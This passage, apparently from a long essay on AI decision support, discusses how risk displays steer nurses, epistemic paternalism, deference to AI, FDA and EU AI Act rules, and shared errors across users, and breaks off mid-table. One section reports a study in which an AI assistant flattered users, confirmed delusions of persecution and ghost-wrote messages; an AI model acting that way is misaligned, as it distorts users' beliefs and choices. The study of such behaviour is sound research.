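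Grundmann's verdict depends on what happens with other patients. If the new wording makes everyone seem sicker, some nurses will falsely believe that a patient with a risk of 2 in 100 is in unusual danger. The steering is then unsafe, and the 20 nurses don't have knowledge even by Grundmann's standard. Grundmann could assess the steering only for patients at 18 in 100, but would need a reason for that restriction, which is the generality problem again. The hospital could avoid these errors by using "deteriorate" only for patients above the usual risk. The word would then just label the figure as higher than usual, and a nurse who treated it as additional evidence would be counting the same evidence twice.

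Levy's account fits this case less well than it fits the CT scan. A doctor orders a scan for a particular patient, but the hospital uses the same sentence for everyone on the ward, so the sentence can't be advice about this patient. Nurses might infer from it that the hospital worries about deterioration in general, but that has no bearing on whether this patient's risk is above the usual. An experiment could measure how much of the effect comes from implied advice by telling some nurses that a computer had picked the wording at random. If the two wordings still affected those nurses differently, the difference would be hard to explain as a response to a recommendation.

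Miyazono's defence is vulnerable to a simple alternative, showing both figures and the usual rate, for example "18 in 100 deteriorate and 82 stay stable; usually about 4 deteriorate." Miyazono doubts that neutral wording would free people from framing, since they would still have judged differently with another wording. Even so, if at least 80 nurses judged the risk correctly from the fuller display, the hospital would have little reason to rely on a frame. Their answers would also help show whether the switch was an enabling nudge. Without such a benchmark, "deteriorate" could count as removing the distortion caused by "stay stable", or "stay stable" as removing the distortion caused by "deteriorate".

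The fuller display also gives nurses some of the benefit of boosting, because they no longer have to convert one figure into the other. But it doesn't teach them to make that conversion when they see a risk framed in only one way elsewhere. Training might teach them, but it would take time, and the designer would still have to choose a wording for the screen.

Besides changing what nurses believe about the risk, the wording may change whether they call the doctor. If it prompts the nurse with a threshold of 0.10 to call, the call fits that nurse's priorities, and Enoch's only complaint is that the wording helps explain it. The same complaint applies if it prompts the nurse with a threshold of 0.25, but that call also goes against the nurse's priorities. A hospital that knows its nurses' thresholds can check for this, because better beliefs about the risk should increase calls only among nurses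 whose thresholds are below 0.18. If calls rise just as much among the others, the wording is affecting calls by some means other than correcting beliefs.

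## Epistemic paternalism: managing what people learn for their own good

A hospital that rewords a risk still shows it to the nurse. It could instead keep some information off the screen because it thinks nurses would judge better without it. Judges can already keep hearsay or a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury, because jurors are liable to give such evidence too much weight.

In a 1991 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman used cases like this to argue against the principle that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should pass on everything relevant if they can easily do so. The jury rule violates this principle, yet it seems to make verdicts more accurate. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, quote Goldman's description of epistemic paternalists as people who "interpose their own judgment rather than allow the audience to exercise theirs", and who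 do so with the audience's eventual beliefs in mind.

### What counts as epistemic paternalism

Most philosophers now start from three conditions that Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij set out in a 2013 book defending the practice.

- Interference: the practice limits people's freedom to inquire as they see fit.
- No consultation: nobody asks them whether they want the interference.
- Improvement: the practice aims, at least in part, to make them better off epistemically, for instance by giving them more true beliefs.

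Aird (2022) checks the jury rule against this list in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*. Jurors don't see all the evidence, the judge doesn't ask their permission, and the purpose is to keep them from forming a false belief. But Bernal and Axtell point out that people who agree to serve as jurors also accept that the court will withhold some information from them, so this standard example may be less paternalistic than it looks.

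Goldman concentrated on withholding evidence. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, objects that this is only one way to interfere. A doctor can tell a patient a test result that the patient asked not to hear. A teacher who wants the class to prefer the simpler of two theories can dwell on simplicity and not mention explanatory power. Someone can also control the order in which people see evidence. Designers of AI displays do all of these things when they add warnings, emphasise some factors and put one reason above another.

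Jackson would also replace "no consultation" with "no consent". A hospital that asks its nurses whether to hide a figure, and hides it even though they say no, has consulted them but is still acting paternalistically. Jackson also requires the interference to be intentional and significant, so that a talkative neighbour does not count as an epistemic paternalist, but admits that it is unclear how much interference is significant.

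### Ahlstrom-Vij's defence

Ahlstrom-Vij argues from the psychology of bias that people make systematic errors and are poor at noticing and correcting their own. Optional help will therefore leave many errors in place, because people who don't see a problem have no reason to accept help. If an outside constraint would reliably reduce the errors, someone may be justified in imposing it without asking them.

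Experiments with AI advice give the argument some support. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, most recognised the problem, but their decisions did not significantly improve. This supports the claim that awareness is not enough, but it doesn't show that somebody else would have managed their information better.

Ahlstrom-Vij imposes two conditions on justified interference. The burden-of-proof condition requires the person who interferes to have good reason to think that everyone affected will probably benefit epistemically. The alignment condition requires other relevant reasons, such as moral and practical ones, to favour the interference or at least not count against it. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers alignment to weighing epistemic reasons against the others because it is often unclear how much knowledge is worth in terms of, say, privacy.

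### Bullock's dilemma

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why making someone's beliefs more accurate should be valuable enough to justify interfering, and finds problems with both available answers.

If epistemic paternalism is justified because accurate beliefs improve people's lives, then it is just ordinary paternalism, which sometimes favours false beliefs. A placebo may relieve a patient's symptoms only if the doctor deceives the patient. Telling patients about a drug's side effects can cause them. Someone who interferes for the sake of well-being can't rule out deception in such cases without being arbitrary. Bullock compares permitting paternalism only for the sake of accurate beliefs to permitting it only for the sake of dental health.

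The other answer is that accurate beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to someone asleep, who learns quantum mechanics without wanting to and gets no benefit from it. This seems wrong. The sleeper's claim to decide whether anyone interferes with them, which Bullock calls personal sovereignty, appears to outweigh the gain in knowledge.

Sovereignty is also a problem for the alignment condition, because if it always counts against interfering with competent adults for their own good, the condition never permits such interference. Bullock thinks this is too strict. In her example, Daphne is pregnant and fears that her child will have Tay-Sachs disease. She has decided not to learn the result of her genetic test, but her doctor knows that it rules the disease out. Telling her would override her decision, but the relief would most likely be worth it. Bullock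 concludes that we have to weigh the reasons after all.

Replying in Bernal and Axtell's collection, Patrick Bondy accepts the first answer and treats epistemic paternalism as a form of ordinary paternalism, valuable because of what accurate beliefs lead to. In the same collection, Michel Croce argues that some interferences avoid the dilemma if we give up the sovereignty model of autonomy, but only for a limited range of projects. Jackson agrees with Bullock about the sleeping student but makes an exception for nudges, because information has to be presented in some order.

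Bondy's reply fits AI displays best, because almost nobody designs them to improve beliefs for their own sake. But it also means that a hospital that hides a figure to help patients has to show that patients do better, not just that nurses' estimates became more accurate.

Bullock's objection is to interfering with people for their own good, so it also applies to less of hospital life than it first seems to. A hospital that manages what nurses see is mainly trying to benefit patients, and an employer can require a nurse to work in a certain way for a patient's sake. The objection has more force against software that manages what patients and consumers learn about their own affairs.

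### Helping without asking

Interference may be hard to do well even if it can be justified in principle. Simpson (2022) argues in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* that helping an inquiry generally requires consulting the inquirer. Simpson relies on a premise that Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij also accept, that a true belief benefits people only if it bears on questions that interest them.

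Suppose you overhear someone in a library looking for books on the Vietnam War, and you hide an unreliable one before they reach the shelf. Even if you mean to help, you may be hiding a book they could use, because people's questions change as they read. This reader may become curious about war photography, or about the battles their father fought in, and the bad history may be a good starting point for either. You would have to ask them to know. People also divide their effort between taking in new information and thinking over what they already know, and they usually have a better sense than anyone else of which would help them at the moment. Simpson compares a good helper to a chess coach who offers expert advice and lets the player decide what to do.

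As Simpson acknowledges, Ahlstrom-Vij can reply that if helping people without asking them is so difficult, the burden-of-proof condition already forbids it in most cases. Simpson also accepts the jury rule, because a trial settles in advance which question the jurors have to answer.

The objection is therefore strongest when the question is open, as it often is in a long conversation with a chatbot. It is weaker for an alert that answers one question, but even then the hidden information may matter for another purpose. A designer might leave a patient's potassium level out of the risk explanation because it barely affects the score, even though the nurse would have used it to spot a medication error.

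A hospital that consults overconfident people risks having them refuse help they need, but it can avoid much of this problem by asking about the rule instead of the individual case. People who would never admit to being biased about the patient in front of them may agree that tired nurses in general misjudge a certain kind of figure. David Godden, also in Bernal and Axtell's collection, similarly argues that knowing we have blind spots can give us reason to consent to interference. The CHARTwatch team consulted clinicians in roughly this way when it asked how many false alarms they would tolerate.

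### Who is competent to interfere

Aird assumes that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified and asks who could carry it out. The example is false information about Covid-19, where the interference consists of removing posts and denying platforms to the people who spread it.

1. There is some reason to adopt such policies, because they can work. Aird cites a finding that the sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned fake news sites from advertising.
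2. Whoever runs the policies should be well placed to serve the epistemic interests of the people affected, and to do so reliably.
3. Only governments and very large companies have the power to run them on the necessary scale.
4. Governments and very large companies are not well placed to serve those interests. Governments have misled their citizens about wars, and platforms profit from keeping users on the site.
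5. So nobody can put the policies into effect.
6. So nobody can effectively combat the falsehoods.

Aird considers the objection that a government which abuses these powers is no longer practising epistemic paternalism, since it has stopped trying to benefit anyone. That may be true by definition, but the government couldn't abuse the powers if nobody had created them. Aird also answers the objection that removing falsehoods doesn't interfere with inquiry, replying that some people want to examine everything, including the falsehoods.

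The last step doesn't follow, because Aird grants in a note that other methods, such as independent fact-checking, may also work. The fourth premise is also too broad. Courts belong to the state, so if the state's record disqualified it from managing evidence, we would have to abandon the jury rule. The jury rule is tolerable because the rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can argue about what to exclude, and a higher court can review the decision. Aird gives a good reason to demand checks like these, but not to conclude that nobody can ever be trusted.

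The puzzle also applies to decision support. A software vendor can hide outputs and knows how the model performed in testing, but it also has a commercial reason to hide failures. The hospital knows its patient population, and the nurse knows the individual patient. Goldman required the person in control to be an expert, but here no single party has all the relevant expertise. A vendor that hides something should therefore at least tell the hospital what it hides and why, and the hospital should let staff challenge the decision to hide it.

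### Hiding, suppressing and warning

Suppose the ward's model is less accurate for patients who have just had surgery, and the designers consider hiding its output for those patients. Of 100 such patients, 10 deteriorate. The model marks 25 as higher risk, and 5 of those 25 deteriorate (20%), compared with 5 of the other 75 (about 7%). The mark is therefore still useful, though weak, evidence that a patient will deteriorate.

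A nurse with an action threshold of 15% who correctly reads the mark as a 20% risk calls the doctor for all 25 marked patients, and 5 of those calls are timely. Without the mark, the nurse knows only that each patient has a 10% risk, and makes no calls. At this threshold a timely call is worth about 5.7 needless ones, so the 5 timely calls outweigh the 20 needless ones, and hiding the mark makes things worse by the nurse's own values. A second nurse has a threshold of 25% but assumes the mark is as reliable as it is for other patients, and so also calls for all 25. For this nurse a timely call is worth only 3 needless ones, so the calls do more harm than good. Hiding the mark would help the second nurse but hurt the first, so it fails the burden-of-proof condition. A note reading "less reliable after surgery: 20 of 100 patients with this mark deteriorate" would help the second nurse without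 hurting the first.

A blank space may also lead a nurse who doesn't know why the figure is missing to assume the patient is safe. If the designers hide the output, they should at least display "no reliable estimate" in its place.

Suppressing explanations that persuade people even when wrong is harder to defend than it looks, because designers don't know in advance which explanations are wrong. If they did, they would correct the predictions. They therefore have to suppress explanations for a whole class of cases, including those where the AI is right. Xu and colleagues' figures for lay users imply that suppressing written explanations would lower average accuracy in any class where the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Patients may also want an explanation for other reasons, such as having something specific to ask a doctor about, which count against suppression under the alignment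 condition. Designers could respect users' choice by telling them that the explanation can be convincing and wrong, then letting them open it on request, though the warning may not protect them.

Adding a warning is the mildest of these designs, and often interferes too little to count as paternalism. Its usefulness depends on where it appears. A note shown only for surgical patients helps a nurse decide which figures to doubt. But "AI can make mistakes" appears beside right and wrong figures alike, so it doesn't help the nurse tell them apart.

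### Whether an output should replace the user's own reasons

All these designs are meant to correct errors, but designers can't identify an error without a view of how far people should rely on the AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two views about systems that have proved more reliable than their users. Preemptionism is the view that the AI's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange defends the total evidence view, that users should add the output to their own reasons.

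The argument for replacing users' judgment with the AI's is that if the AI has a better track record than they do, mixing in their own opinions can only make the result worse. But a track record is an average over all cases, and users may know something about the case in front of them. In the earlier invented example of a well-calibrated screen, a nurse who let a displayed 20% replace a well-founded worry would treat a 60% risk as 20%.

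Lange adds that familiar objections to deferring to human experts apply more strongly to AI. Good performance statistics make a system look infallible, it shows no hesitation that might alert the user to an error, and it can give a doctor a verdict without reasons. The last two points fit an image classifier better than a current language model, which readily produces reasons and expressions of doubt, though those reasons may not help.

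On Lange's version of the total evidence view, users defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- the question is outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

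Lange thinks few current systems deserve even this conditional deference, though narrow medical imaging tools come closest. Such deference would require sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies.

The rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, because the user defers whenever none of the exceptions applies. It differs mainly in the fourth exception, which a confident user can nearly always claim. The expert panel judged most of the Kenyan clinicians' refusals to follow red alerts unjustified, yet many of those clinicians presumably believed they had information the software lacked.

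Still, the choice between the two views affects what a tester records and what the screen should show. Suppose a nurse disregards a score because the oxygen sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. A preemptionist counts this as relying too little on a superior system. On Lange's view the nurse is correct, even if the patient then deteriorates for some other reason. A tester who accepts Lange's view therefore has to ask nurses why they disagreed with the score. A preemptionist also has a reason to hide vital signs that might lead nurses to second-guess the score, whereas nurses can apply Lange's exceptions only if the screen shows where the model has been tested and what it leaves out.

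### Warnings about the user's own experience

Some warnings tell users how to understand their own dealings with an AI. Developers and regulators caution people against attributing feelings or agency to chatbots, and some chatbots interrupt long conversations to suggest a break. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that these measures treat people who have long or personal conversations with an AI as confused, without finding out whether they are.

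Bye and Kuhlmann argue that authority over what others should believe has to be earned. Anyone who claims it should start by treating people as competent to report their own experience, show sufficient grounds before overriding those reports, and remain open to correction. In their view, the institutions behind the warnings have done none of this. Nobody has settled what these systems are, and the warnings go to everyone without individual assessment. A user who objects may then seem to confirm the diagnosis. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, many complained that they had lost something they valued. Bye and Kuhlmann report that others treated these complaints as evidence of dangerous dependency.

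They believe the harm is greatest for neurodivergent people and others who think better in long exchanges with a system that doesn't tire or judge how they communicate. They also describe a loop in which warnings make people reluctant to admit to using AI this way, so researchers see less of it, and its apparent rarity helps justify the warnings.

Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies can design products to exploit attachment, and that children and people in crisis are at risk. They ask for a fairer procedure, in which institutions weigh the harm of wrongly dismissing people's experience against the harm of leaving real confusion alone. Developers should justify limits on long conversations, list them in a public register, and give users a way to contest them. Researchers should look for self-censorship, the people most affected should help design the rules, and outsiders should audit the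 platforms.

Bye and Kuhlmann draw a useful distinction between warning about a product and correcting a person. "This chatbot tends to agree with you" gives users a fact they can apply, while "what you feel in these conversations is an illusion" replaces their interpretation with someone else's. But the argument is theoretical, and Bye and Kuhlmann don't measure how often warnings silence or discredit anyone. The loop is also hard to test, since it would fit with either few complaints or many, though the measures of self-censorship they propose would help. And people who know that a chatbot is not human can still be harmed by believing what it says.

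### How often conversations go wrong

The best evidence on that harm is in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion, and for distorted value judgements as severe if the user systematically handed moral questions to the AI.

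One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual users' messages.

| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
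| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, health and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | below 1% |

Distorted beliefs most often arose when the AI flattered users by endorsing what they already thought. In some conversations, the AI "confirmed" that relatives or governments were persecuting the user. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and a few users later regretted messages that no longer seemed to be their own.

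These rates could be too low or too high. People who regret following advice may never return to say so, which would make the measured rate of actual harm too low. Severe cases are so rare that even a few errors by the rating model could greatly inflate their number. If it wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of potential belief distortion would be mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Anthropic researchers also used one of the company's models to judge conversations with its own product, and the models involved are now a year old.

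The results partly support Bye and Kuhlmann. Roughly 92% of even the conversations about relationships showed no more than mild potential for disempowerment, so a warning that treats everyone as confused will be wrong about most of the people who see it. Such a warning is hard to reconcile with the burden-of-proof condition. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, and that they don't want to pathologise it. But they say emotional attachment may make harm more likely, and they found higher rates of potential and actual disempowerment among more attached users. This is a correlation, and Bye and Kuhlmann would want to know what those users thought was happening.

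Other results count against relying on users' own accounts. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. People can value a conversation that is misleading them, so their accounts are good evidence of what it meant to them but weaker evidence of whether the beliefs they took from it are true.

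Flattery is the main cause of the distorted beliefs, so developers can often change what the AI asserts and leave the user's interpretation alone. For example, a chatbot can decline to confirm a conspiracy it has no information about without telling the user how to understand their feelings.

### What developers promise

Developers address some of this in their published principles. Bye and Kuhlmann report that OpenAI's specification instructs its models to discourage language and patterns of interaction that could contribute to emotional reliance. This covers attachment, but someone can avoid attachment and still accept every answer unexamined. Anthropic deals more directly with reasoning in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

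Stating a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Developers often train models partly on what people prefer, and Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who was giving feedback could explain that. To make models follow such principles, developers will sometimes have to train them away from answers that users like. If developers do this without asking users first, they are also deciding what is good for other people's thinking, and that decision needs the same justification as hiding a figure from a nurse.

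## Legal lines between supporting and directing a judgement

In the United States, FDA regulation of clinical software can depend on whether the software supports a professional's judgement or directs it. The European Union's AI Act will instead require developers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can interpret an output correctly and overrule it. Under both laws, companies have to judge, before anyone has used a product, whether it helps people understand or decides for them.

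### The US exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed clinical software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device.

1. Inputs: it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
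3. Support: its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Review: its purpose is to let those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. It can still be sold, but the FDA may require clearance or approval first. Software that advises patients always fails the support criterion, which covers only software that advises professionals.

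Whether software supports a judgement and whether it allows review both depend on what the software is intended to do. In principle, a tool could qualify even if busy clinicians accepted every recommendation without reading the reasons, provided its maker designed it for clinicians who would read them.

In guidance that is not legally binding, the FDA interprets the support criterion as covering software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but not software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. This leaves a lot of room for steering. For example, writing a risk as "about 1 in 6" because it worries people more than "18%" would probably count as influence, which the FDA permits.

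### From lists to single recommendations

In September 2022, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* separated support from direction largely by the number of options the software gave. Software met the support criterion if it listed several diagnoses or treatments, even in ranked order, but not if it gave a single specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a specific condition. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that a user who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

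The evidence for this was thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Lists can also increase this bias. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists repeated the model's mistakes most often when they saw five possible diagnoses.

The 2022 line didn't match the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive outputs either. The ward's 0.18 is descriptive, but it would have failed because it is a risk score. An alert advising a doctor to cancel a duplicate test is prescriptive, yet the FDA accepted it, probably because a doctor can confirm in seconds that the test is a duplicate. If so, the alert was acceptable because the doctor could easily check it, regardless of the number of options it gave.

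According to Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, critics argued that the rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" into their tools even where guidelines pointed to one best course. The critics have a point, because if guidelines recommend one antibiotic for a patient, adding two worse ones gives the doctor nothing useful to weigh. A developer could also steer doctors about as strongly by ranking the preferred drug first as by recommending it alone. MedTech Dive reports that an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA to let exempt software recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and to stop treating urgency as an automatic reason for regulation.

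The FDA partly granted the first request. It issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

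FDA officials explained in a March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software giving a single recommendation still fails the support criterion and that the agency is choosing not to act on the failure. Cooley therefore overstates the change by describing it as allowing a single recommendation to count as non-device software. Danzis and Dworkin warn companies that the FDA's choice is policy rather than law, so a later administration could reverse it.

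The change also leaves the FDA's reasoning incomplete. The agency still treats a specific recommendation as directing judgement, but it has deleted its explanation that people accept single answers too readily. Its remaining discussion of automation bias is about urgent decisions.

### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

Danzis and Dworkin note that the FDA doesn't say how a developer should decide whether a single recommendation is appropriate. In practice the developer makes the first judgement, and the FDA may never examine it.

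Part of the difficulty is that "only one option" can describe either an estimate or a decision. A patient has one estimated risk, so there is no reason for software that displays 0.18 to list alternatives. Whether to call the doctor at 0.18 also depends on values, so more than one answer can be reasonable. At the town hall, officials treated estimates like decisions by applying the same policy to single risk scores as to single treatments.

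In one of the FDA's examples, software assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist. Two patients with the same history might reasonably want different care, especially if one is much more reluctant to have surgery. If the developer's only evidence that one course is appropriate is that the software selected it, the reasoning is circular.

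The threshold formula suggests a better test. An action is the only appropriate one if everyone with a reasonable view of the benefits and harms would take it. Suppose a survey of clinicians and patients finds that reasonable risk thresholds for calling the doctor range from 0.05 to 0.30. If the risk is above 0.30, "Call the doctor" is the only appropriate recommendation, and if it is below 0.05, the software could recommend waiting. Between the two, the software should display the risk and leave the choice open. A developer would still have to decide whose thresholds count as reasonable, but the FDA or a hospital could inspect and dispute that decision.

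### Independent review and urgent decisions

For the review criterion, the FDA recommends disclosing the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method and the data it is based on, and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output show which of the individual patient's data are missing or unexpected.

Software that gives doctors a list of options can still count as a medical device if it doesn't show them enough of the basis for that list. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the variables that most influenced the list. In another, software ranks depression treatments without giving doctors the full study reports or identifying the studies that best match the patient. Both meet the other criteria but count as devices because they fail the review criterion.

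In 2026 the FDA relaxed this advice somewhat. Developers can now describe their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and the FDA wants them to avoid overloading users by starting with the information most relevant to the decision. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcome the change in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* because it helps companies protect proprietary technology. It should help clinicians too, since few will read a long technical description during a shift. But the developer now has to judge which facts matter most to a decision that supposedly belongs to the clinician.

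At the town hall, officials said that software built on a language model may qualify if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. But a language model can write plausible reasons for almost any recommendation, and those reasons may not be what produced it. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, for example, GPT-4V explained predictions that a separate model had made. A doctor who checks such reasons against the patient's record may well catch a bad recommendation, but is not reviewing its actual basis.

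The FDA notes that developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the review criterion, though officials said they had no specific tests to recommend. A comprehension test could show whether clinicians understand the stated basis for a recommendation. A developer could test whether clinicians can use that basis independently by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of each they accept.

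Urgent software fails the review criterion because a clinician with only minutes to act is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its output. In 2022 urgency also counted against software under the support criterion, but officials now consider it only under the review criterion. This change hardly helps the makers of urgent software, since the new enforcement policy excuses only a failure of the support criterion. The FDA would therefore leave alone the software that predicts future heart problems, but would regulate a version that predicts problems in the next 24 hours. It also regulates sepsis alarms and software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration. A US version of the ward's system that used such readings would very likely be a device.

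Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear how far ahead a prediction must look to escape regulation. Officials later said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the review criterion, and that use in acute care doesn't by itself decide whether a tool passes. They ask whether the professional has time to consider the basis for the prediction. A score may therefore pass if a doctor studies it on a morning round but fail if it is sent to a nurse's phone as an emergency alert.

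There is a good case for this rule, because a regulator can check the software when users can't check its recommendations. The risk lies with exempt software, whose users may be the only outsiders who check it. They can read the developer's account of its validation studies but can't repeat the studies. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise manufacturers, worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has validated the software properly.

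### Correct interpretation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and tools for ranking job applicants. Supporting a professional's judgement does not exempt such a system, though it can in the United States.

Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and the information needed to interpret its output. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

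- understand its capacities and limitations;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- "correctly interpret" its output;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The word "correctly" presupposes that an output has a correct interpretation and that someone can state it. That holds for a calibrated probability of 0.18 but may not hold for a paragraph from a language model. Interpreting the label "high risk" correctly could mean understanding only that the patient is above somebody's threshold, or it could also mean agreeing that the risk is high.

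Article 14 supports the narrower meaning because it lists correct interpretation separately from the power to disregard the output. If interpreting "Call the doctor" correctly meant agreeing to call, anyone who disregarded that output would have misinterpreted it. Lawmakers evidently expected that people could understand a recommendation and still reject it.

Article 13's phrase "use it appropriately" is less protective. Another part of the Act requires organisations to follow the developer's instructions when using high-risk systems. Suppose the instructions for the ward screen require a call whenever the risk is above 0.15. A nurse who sees 0.18 and waits has interpreted the figure correctly and used the power to disregard it, but the hospital could say that the nurse used the system inappropriately. A developer can therefore use the instructions to prescribe a conclusion that Article 14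 would not count as part of interpreting the output.

Awareness and the power to override an AI may also protect users less than they appear to. In Li and colleagues' experiment, knowing that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve people's decisions. Requiring users to justify an override can deter them from making one, even when they are allowed to.

### The postponed EU rules

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them along with most other rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the main deadline had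 been 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and the national bodies that will assess systems were behind schedule.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a risk display that went on the market in early 2028 without Articles 13 and 14 ever applying to it.

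The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Developers and organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and too burdensome for small ones. However, interpreting an AI's output correctly depends on the user's training as well as the system's design.

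The duties for medical devices could end up narrower than Articles 13 and 14 suggest, because the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission is also responsible for guidelines on applying these articles, and those guidelines would be a good place to define what it means to interpret an AI's output correctly.

### What the developer selects

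| | US exemption | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the law | Frees qualifying software from device regulation | Adds duties to high-risk software |
| What users must be able to do | Independently review the basis for a recommendation | Interpret the output correctly and override it |
| Single recommendation | Fails, but the FDA won't enforce if only one option is appropriate | Allowed, subject to the same duties |
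| Urgent alert | Does not qualify | Allowed, subject to the same duties |
| Who selects the information for review | The developer, with advice from the FDA | The developer, within required headings |

In the United States, independent review can take the place of regulation, so an exempt tool depends heavily on clinicians noticing its mistakes. The EU requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards, such as accuracy and risk management requirements, so less depends on the user. The EU's approach looks safer in theory, but nobody can yet know how well it works.

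Both approaches rely on the developer to select what users review. Suppose again that the ward's model performs poorly on patients who have just had surgery. The FDA recommends telling clinicians about groups for which performance is untested or highly variable, and Article 13 calls for information about performance on specific groups where appropriate. Either should reveal the weakness if the developer examined surgical patients separately. If not, the nurse could correctly interpret everything on the screen and in the instructions and still have no reason to doubt the score.

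The hospital is better placed to find such a gap, because it can compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own surgical patients. The AI Act will require organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use, but according to the developer's instructions. A hospital that checks only what those instructions cover could miss the same patients the developer did.

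## When many users are given the same reading

If the ward's score is too low for patients who have just had surgery, it is too low on every nurse's screen. Nurses who estimated the risk by eye would also make mistakes, but not always about the same patients. A display that does little harm to any one user can still harm a group, because its users share its errors and a doubt that only a few would have raised may no longer occur to anyone. This loss of variety in judgements across people who use the same or similar systems is called homogenization.

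### Five judges and one AI

Suppose five judges vote on yes-or-no questions, and each judge is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.837.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. Suppose all five instead follow the same AI, which is right 80% of the time. Each judge improves by ten percentage points, but the panel's accuracy falls to 80% because the five votes are always identical. A study that measured only the judges' individual accuracy would show the improvement and miss the panel's decline.

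People rarely follow an AI every time, so the next table assumes that each judge follows it in a random share of cases and otherwise votes independently.

| Each judge follows the AI in | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
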